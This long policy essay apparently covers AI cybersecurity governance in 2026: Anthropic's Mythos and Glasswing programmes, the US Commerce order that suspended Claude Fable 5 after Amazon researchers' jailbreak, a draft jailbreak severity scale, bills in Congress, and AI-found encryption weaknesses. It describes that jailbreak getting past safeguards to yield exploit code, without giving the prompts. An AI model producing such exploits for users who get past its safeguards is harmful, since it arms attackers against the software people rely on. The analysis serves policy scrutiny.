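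The terms were a decision about secrecy, and Anthropic and its partners had settled them in private contracts. Thompson's second-order publicity requires that people outside those contracts be able to debate the terms. A legislator's complaint and a newspaper report made that debate possible.

Soon after the change, Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, published an account of its tests. Its chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, said Mythos Preview was similar to other models at finding bugs but could combine several minor ones into a single serious attack. This information is useful to other defenders, who often leave minor bugs unrepaired for years, but of very little use to attackers. The original agreements may have discouraged much harmless sharing like this.

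OpenAI announced a rival programme, Daybreak, around the time Anthropic loosened its terms. Anyone could fill in a short form to ask OpenAI to scan their code with its latest cybersecurity model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company wanted to work with "as many companies as possible now".

Daybreak was more open than Glasswing about who could ask for help, but a scan gives the applicant much less than direct use of a model. Someone with direct use can point the model at other people's software, while a scan produces only a report on one set of code. The company doing the scan must still check who owns the code, or it may give an attacker a list of flaws in someone else's software. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them its less restricted models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's scanning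 service, once it ran on Mythos 5, worked much like Daybreak, so the two companies' approaches have become more alike.

### Schneier and Lie's critique

Bruce Schneier and David Lie published *Mythos and Cybersecurity* ten days after the launch. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and took its decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness, but they objected that the public had so little information to judge that decision by.

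Schneier and Lie first asked how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but it had not said how many mistaken reports the model produced before anyone filtered them. Schneier and Lie noted that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in sound code. If most of a model's reports are wrong, skilled people have to sort through them, and the model is much less useful to a novice attacker. The false-alarm rate therefore affects how dangerous the model is as well as how useful it is.

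They also objected that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic would inevitably miss things, and if it missed a flaw in a hospital's software, patients would suffer from a choice they had no part in.

Schneier and Lie also argued that language models do best on material like their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux operating system. The models are probably weaker on the software in pacemakers, factory controls and regional banks. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the knowledge the model lacks, but the first 50 organisations given access had few people who could do the same for defenders. Schneier and Lie suggested giving access to academics and specialists in these fields.

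They called for independent audits under internationally coordinated rules, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers in universities and civil society. They did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone, and hardly any of their proposals would require Anthropic to reveal an unpatched flaw. Wider access does carry some risk, since each new user could misuse the model or lose a password.

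The essay also questioned how much of an advance the model was, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. In June Schneier went further and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He may be right, and Cloudflare's account partly supports him, but the evidence of an advance is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two. Mythos Preview's results on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks also suggest an advance in exploitation.

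### What the later data settled

Anthropic has partly answered the question about false alarms. In May the reviewers' confirmation rate was 90.6 per cent, much better than the critics had feared, and by November the rate for all reviewed flaws was 94.2 per cent. But the firms review the most serious-looking reports first and had checked only about a sixth of the total, so the rate for the other 31,590 could be quite different.

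Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were low-severity flaws, and he was undecided on the other nine. About three-quarters of the 25 he had judged were therefore false alarms. In an earlier batch, according to VulnCheck, the model reported five flaws in curl and only one was real. One project can't represent all 680, but curl's experience shows how much work a maintainer may have to do when nobody else has checked the reports.

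VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity has followed the project since April and doubts the 94.2 per cent rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws listed about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, but only 217 flaws marked as fixed. The duplicates are weaker evidence against the rate than they seem, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it counts any flaw the reviewers found to be real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to repair it. Still, duplicate reports take up maintainers' time, which the rate does not reflect.

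Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the patch rate look like about half a per cent, but maintainers had not yet been told about most of those flaws. The dashboard lists 629 patches rather than 217, probably because the ledger withholds the details of a recently patched flaw until users have had time to update. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's data and similarly concluded that part of the criticism is valid and part rests on a misreading.

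Outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without telling anyone, and Cornelißen notes that none of those repairs appear in the public data. In a survey by Anthropic, some of the partners said they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Reuters gives a figure of 5,500 for Anthropic's own scanning up to October. If the partners' figure is right, most of Glasswing's benefit is in work that outsiders can't check. Without publishing any of the flaws, an auditor could confirm how many the partners had patched, which is close to what Schneier and Lie had asked for.

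Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. OpenAI's critics and supporters disagreed in the same way about why GPT-2 caused no visible harm.

Not much has changed on the question of who is protected first. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but it still runs the programme and sells access to the models. Axios reported that organisations spent two months in the spring lobbying Anthropic for access. The US government now helps to vet the top tier. This adds a public authority of a sort, but it does not answer to people in other countries whose hospitals and power stations are at stake.

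Anthropic has responded better to the complaint about specialists. The June expansion extended access to the power, water and health care sectors, and in October Anthropic started a programme that sends engineers to work with the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. Individual researchers can also apply for access, but they must have reported flaws before. That requirement could exclude the kind of person Schneier and Lie had in mind, such as an expert on heart monitors who has never worked in security.

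In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged of the project that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and it described its review of possible flaws as "bottlenecked" by a shortage of people. Its remedies include a free scanning service for open-source projects and a $35 million fund. The fund consists of Claude credits, which recipients can use to draft patches and sort reports but not to pay volunteers to read them.

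### Anthropic's forecast about rival models

The limited release provides a head start only until other companies catch up. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without adequate safeguards. That period has only just begun, running from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027.

OpenAI reached the forecast level early, when GPT-5.5 roughly matched the preview. In results that Anthropic published in November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent on a test of simulated attacks and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent. The comparison is loose because each company used its own set of tasks. But Mythos 5.1 is a later model than the preview, so OpenAI has probably passed the forecast level. Anthropic gave no score on this test for Google's model, so there is evidence for only one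 rival, and the forecast was for "many".

Anthropic's ordinary models have also caught up. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6 per cent on the same test with its safeguards switched off, more than Mythos 5.1. The public therefore depends on safeguards of a kind that Anthropic said in May nobody had yet built. The company now considers its safeguards good enough for general release, although it describes them as conservative and says they block most security work, including some that is harmless.

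Open-weight models would end the head start, because users can remove their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that they trail closed models in hacking by four to seven months, which would put one at Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. GLM-5.3 moved closer to that level in October by writing attacks against Firefox, but it worked from published repairs, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Once an open model can find unknown flaws, attackers will be able to use it to search for the thousands of open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported but maintainers have not yet patched.

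## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. In June 2026, the US government overrode the company's choice of users for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a letter it did not publish. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards. At launch, only a few Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

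### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It required the company to have a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Willison (2026), who ran a script to detect when Fable 5 stopped working, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

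Commerce loosened the order in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The less protected model thus returned first, which makes sense because only selected organisations could access it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July.

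### What each side knew

The order stemmed from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to the general description in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

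*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given publicly by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

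Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It said the government had given it only oral evidence, so it had to work out which report had prompted the order. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything.

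The two accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic had. According to Bove, Politico reported that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, the order was less of a surprise than Anthropic's statement suggests, although such requests would not replace the evidence against the model. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned the discovery of minor flaws but omitted the exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June.

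By then Anthropic had tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. This suggested that Fable 5 added little risk beyond what other models already posed. Anthropic had the most to gain from that argument, but the argument has some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and said Amazon's team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

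The comparison is not quite conclusive, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards is far better at hacking than Haiku 4.5. A gap in those safeguards could therefore matter more, even if the first output it lets through is harmless. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the model's stronger abilities. The public cannot tell whether Sacks's phrase refers only to the exploit code that Anthropic described or to something worse.

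At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, is responsible for this work. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have one serious hole, but the centre's reported view makes the case for an emergency harder to understand.

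### The "is informed" letter

The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a private written notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft rule, invite comments or hold a hearing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government does not make such letters public. Kessler told the House hearing that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that nobody had carried out an interagency review of this one.

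Commerce had mostly used these letters to stop sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Speed and secrecy are easy to defend in those cases, because a buyer warned months ahead would presumably stock up. A model with users all over the world is a different case. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the power "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

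Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis strained. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But it restricted access for nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military use it feared. It also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

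It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

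Commerce could answer that a determined user can train a copy of a model on its replies to enough questions, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review argues against this by analogy with ordinary software, since the rule on releases to foreigners excludes compiled programs even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from one to its source code. Rozenshtein was more willing to call the government's authority plausible, but thought it clearest for the weights, which never leave Anthropic's servers. A ban on sharing the weights would barely have affected the public, but it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

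### Giving reasons when the evidence is secret

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Commerce a letter with 12 questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) reproduces the letter. The members asked what the factual basis for the order was, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, what would make it lift the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide. They offered to discuss the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

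Most of the answers would not have helped an attacker. Commerce could have announced the legal test on 12 June, since citing a regulation reveals nothing about a jailbreak. It could have given an end date, or the conditions for ending the order, and named the official or court that would hear an appeal. Publishing a severity standard is equally safe, since a rule that the government will act when a jailbreak gives a novice the abilities of an expert hacker would not help anyone find such a jailbreak. The lack of a public severity standard for Commerce to cite is a fault in the policy, unrelated to secrecy.

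Publishing the prompts immediately would have invited people to copy the technique and try it on more serious targets, and so would publishing the exploit code if any of the flaws were still unpatched. Announcing only that a jailbreak existed carried the smaller risk of encouraging others to look for one. But Anthropic had already said at the launch that people would find some jailbreaks, and it revealed the suspected cause on the evening of the order.

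There was also much less reason to keep the prompts secret once Anthropic could block them, less than three weeks later. Officials could then have explained what had alarmed them.

Withholding written evidence from Anthropic is the hardest decision to justify. Coordinated disclosure would have given the company the details first. Anthropic already had the model and all its abilities, so sending it a full report would not have spread anything dangerous. The company could then have started fixing the problem or shown that the report was wrong.

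Officials could have published a notice of a few sentences, stating that they had seen a way around the safeguards of a widely used model, that the danger met a published level of severity, and that the order would expire in 14 days unless renewed. In a real emergency, they could publish the notice a day or two after the order. Just Security proposed similar public guidance, covering the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness.

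Even a short notice might be impossible if the government had acted on secret intelligence, for example that a foreign spy agency was already using the jailbreak. Stating how severe the danger was could then reveal what American agencies had overheard. A judge or a congressional committee would have to examine the evidence in private, which has the drawbacks that Thompson recognised. Neither Sacks's account nor Kessler's public answers suggested such a reason, but officials protecting a source would not have mentioned it.

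The lack of reasons also made it possible to suspect that the order was a punishment. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but people outside the government could not tell whether the motive was security or resentment. A published standard that applied to every company would have helped them judge.

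### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, even though, if Anthropic's tests are right, Haiku 4.5 would do what the classifier keeps Fable 5 from doing.

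In a letter of 30 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

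Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. It also notes that the specific terms of the commitments remained undisclosed. Customers who had lost access to the model overnight had no part in the talks and gained no protection against losing it again.

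The settlement also made a new voluntary policy seem less voluntary. On 2 June, ten days before the order that took Fable 5 offline, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But after the dispute, Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told the House that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Other developers will probably not feel free to decline after seeing Anthropic lose its best model for 18 days.

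The executive order also directed security officials to develop a classified process for deciding which models the scheme covers. Test questions about cyberattacks may well need to be classified, but the level of ability that brings a company under the scheme is a policy matter, which legislators could debate without seeing the questions.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one, modelled on the system security teams use to score software flaws. The draft has four criteria, which the right-hand column below applies to Amazon's jailbreak using public information.

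| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts | Low, by Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack | Low, by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try | Possibly high, if ordinary questions were enough |
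| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already well known online | Uncertain |

The June 2026 outline does not explain how to combine the scores in this table, so two people could fill it in identically and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. Adding the scores would make an easy, well-known trick that achieves nothing look moderately serious. Multiplying them would keep that trick's score low, but it would also give too low a score to a devastating jailbreak that only a few specialists can find, even though foreign intelligence agencies employ such specialists.

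Like most marginal-risk tests, the first criterion can miss risk that builds up through small increases over successive releases. Scoring against a fixed date would help here too.

A scale like this could still make it much easier for officials to give public reasons. They could publish the four scores, and who assigned them, while keeping the prompts secret. The scores would be more credible if someone other than the model's developer assigned them. Discoverability would need regular rescoring, since a jailbreak becomes more severe on this measure as soon as somebody posts it online.

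Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could assist cyberattacks. It promised that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and that it would take immediate countermeasures against the most severe cases. The programme gives outsiders an established way to report flaws to the people who can fix them. But Anthropic still decides how serious each report is, and the June dispute was about whether it had judged severity correctly.

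### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic had complained that the order did not come from a "transparent, fair, clear" process laid down in law. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals for such a process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

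| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what evidence | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk | Developers' safety frameworks, and their reasons for major changes |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | Evaluation before release | At least that any newly released advanced model has approval |
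| SAFE AI Act | The government, under emergency powers | A "serious and immediate danger" | More about developers' safety practices, according to its sponsors |

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most precise. It defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the text gives the secretary power to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

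The June order would have been hard to defend under this test. A handful of minor flaws falls far short of $1 billion of damage, so Commerce would have had to show that the same jailbreak could lead to something much worse. But Anthropic could not have excluded the risk by citing its comparison with other models, because the bill, like SB 53, disregards information available elsewhere only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model.

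The FRONTIER Act would make public much of what was missing in June. The regulator would have to publish its proposed rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, for comment. Licensed independent organisations would assess the largest developers, and state attorneys general could ask to receive certain reports. The July text also counts any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The July text would have overridden some state laws, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

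Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. Under such a law, the dispute over Fable 5 would have happened before the launch, so no customer would have lost a model they relied on. But the public might never have heard about it, because a company negotiating for approval has good reason to keep quiet. Publishing decisions is therefore even more important under a licensing law than under an emergency power.

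The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are asking experts for comments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill with due process, civil penalties and a "targeted" emergency power. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. With access to the models, such outsiders could have examined the jailbreak in June and given a view independent of both Anthropic and Amazon.

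Anthropic has also drafted a bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above the same thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies might pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to Commerce. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft would have protected Anthropic from the June order, but it would also make officials wait until they could show that a disaster was close.

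## The undisclosed weaknesses in internet encryption

The Commerce Department put its June order against Fable 5 in a letter, which Bloomberg could publish. Later in 2026 the government reportedly asked AI companies to stop a whole line of research on encryption, but no such request has become public. Encryption is the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. In December federal agencies and two AI companies confirmed newly found weaknesses in some of the encryption people use every day, but did not say which.

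### What public-key encryption rests on

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank have to agree on a secret key, although they share no secret beforehand and anyone may be listening. Public-key encryption lets them do it. Each side publishes one number and keeps a related number private. Calculating the public number from the private one is easy, but an eavesdropper would have to do the reverse, which is very hard.

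In RSA, one of the two main methods, the easy direction is multiplication. Anyone can multiply 641 by 6,700,417 on paper and get 4,294,967,297, but finding the two factors from the answer takes far longer. In RSA, the product is commonly 617 digits long. The other main method uses elliptic curves. A user starts from an agreed point on a curve, repeats a fixed operation a secret number of times, and publishes the final point. On P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, the best publicly known attack with ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps to recover the secret number. A machine doing a trillion steps a second would need about 10 billion billion years.

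Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust the methods because mathematicians have looked for shortcuts for decades without finding a good enough one, at least in public. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (September 2026), Pimpale called these hardness assumptions shaky and warned that AI might overturn them.

Mathematicians do know a shortcut, but it needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has built. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), summarizing a June 2026 executive order, notes that foreign actors may already be doing this.

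Post-quantum standards replace the vulnerable problems with others that quantum computers are not known to solve. The main standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given location is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in that many dimensions. Stern (2026) lists the methods approved for US national security systems: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update is genuine. AES-256, the cipher that scrambles the data once both sides have a key, stays in use.

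The upgrade is slow because both ends of a connection need the new software, and some devices are hard to update. The June order gave the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to change how they agree on keys and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

### From private reports to public warnings

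In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports for Axios that AI companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA breaks foreign codes for the US government and protects the government's secret systems.

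The administration then asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the companies had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The two sources said that Google's cryptography research stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it.

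The first official notice came on 2 December, when the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use but do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies backed the call. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), a mathematical cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

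In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not mention a pause.

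The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules and had shown them to AI companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings in AI-backed codebreaking, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

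The NSA said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies targeting their technology and staff (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). An agency could ask for a pause in codebreaking research and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general, so the statement is not quite a denial. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the NSA did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research. As of that day, the government had published no rule on such research, and neither it nor the companies had named an affected method.

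### What the companies and agencies withheld

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They lie in the underlying mathematics of some encryption in use, and have always existed | Which methods have them |
| The discovery | Researchers at two companies made it separately, with unreleased models | How the attacks work |
| Timing | "In recent months" | The exact dates |
| The danger | No immediate threat to the public | How much computing power an attack would need |
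| What remains safe | The federal post-quantum standards | Whether larger keys would protect today's methods for a while |
| What to do | Move to those standards quickly | When, if ever, the details will come out |

One outside body, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has confirmed part of this after a briefing from the NSA. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the centre said the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use.

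The two reassurances differ slightly. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, while the agencies ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The agencies' wording does not rule out a very expensive attack that a government could use against a few important targets. This may be reading too much into one word, but a ministry or a newspaper with confidential sources would want to know whether such an attack is possible.

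Withholding the methods is easy to defend. The dates are sensitive too, since a rival who knew them could estimate which generation of models was capable of the discovery, and so how soon its own models would be. But the dates would also show how long the government and the companies waited before warning anyone. If the first reports arrived in the summer, the public waited between three and six months. Some of that time presumably went into checking the findings and preparing advice, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

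### A warning that gives something away

Even without technical details, the announcement was an idea hazard. Every codebreaking agency could learn from it that a search with strong AI models can find weaknesses in encryption that people rely on. Two companies had succeeded separately, which suggests that neither was just lucky. The hint was less useful than it would have been a year earlier, because Pimpale had raised the possibility in public and any agency that followed AI's progress in mathematics would have thought of trying.

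The government could hardly have kept quiet and still protected people, because it can order federal agencies to upgrade but has to persuade banks, hospitals and foreign companies. If it had moved its deadlines forward and blamed quantum computers, it would have misled the public about the reason, and organisations that had heard about quantum computers for years might well have kept waiting. The real warning quickly led Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their plans. It also led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

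The instructions gave away more than the announcement did. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of its most sensitive systems to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, an overview by an independent security expert, collects the guesses that followed:

- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, studied which methods the guidance singled out. Valsorda inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
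- Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

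Schneier also warned that cryptographers, unlike most people, may call a method "broken" once an attack takes less work than expected, even if nobody could carry it out. If a new attack on P-256 took 2^100 steps instead of 2^128, the machine doing a trillion steps a second would still need 40 billion years. At 2^64 steps, it would need about seven months. A newspaper could report either attack as "P-256 broken", though only the second would be an emergency.

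The warning did more harm without any such figure. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Soghoian worries most about a rushed upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down while it happens.

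Officials could probably have published a little more at small risk. Most public-key encryption on the internet belongs to one of two families, so naming the affected family would not have narrowed an attacker's search much, and attackers could already read Prince's and Schneier's posts. A hospital could have used a rough severity estimate, such as an assurance that no existing computer could complete an attack within five years, to decide whether to replace its equipment that winter or in the normal cycle. The estimate might have become wrong as the attack improved, and a foreign agency could have learned from it how much work remained. But organisations deciding how fast to spend money needed some idea of the urgency, and without one they relied on rumours.

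The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, has made only one statement, on 3 December. It named no method and did not appear to address the private discoveries. Soghoian thinks that NIST should speak for the government and that officials should brief academic cryptographers and let them talk. As he understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy and could lose access to further information if they break that promise.

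### The lattice results of 30 November

Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published other AI-assisted results on encryption. The results concerned lattices, the basis of the main post-quantum standards, and included a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra structure.

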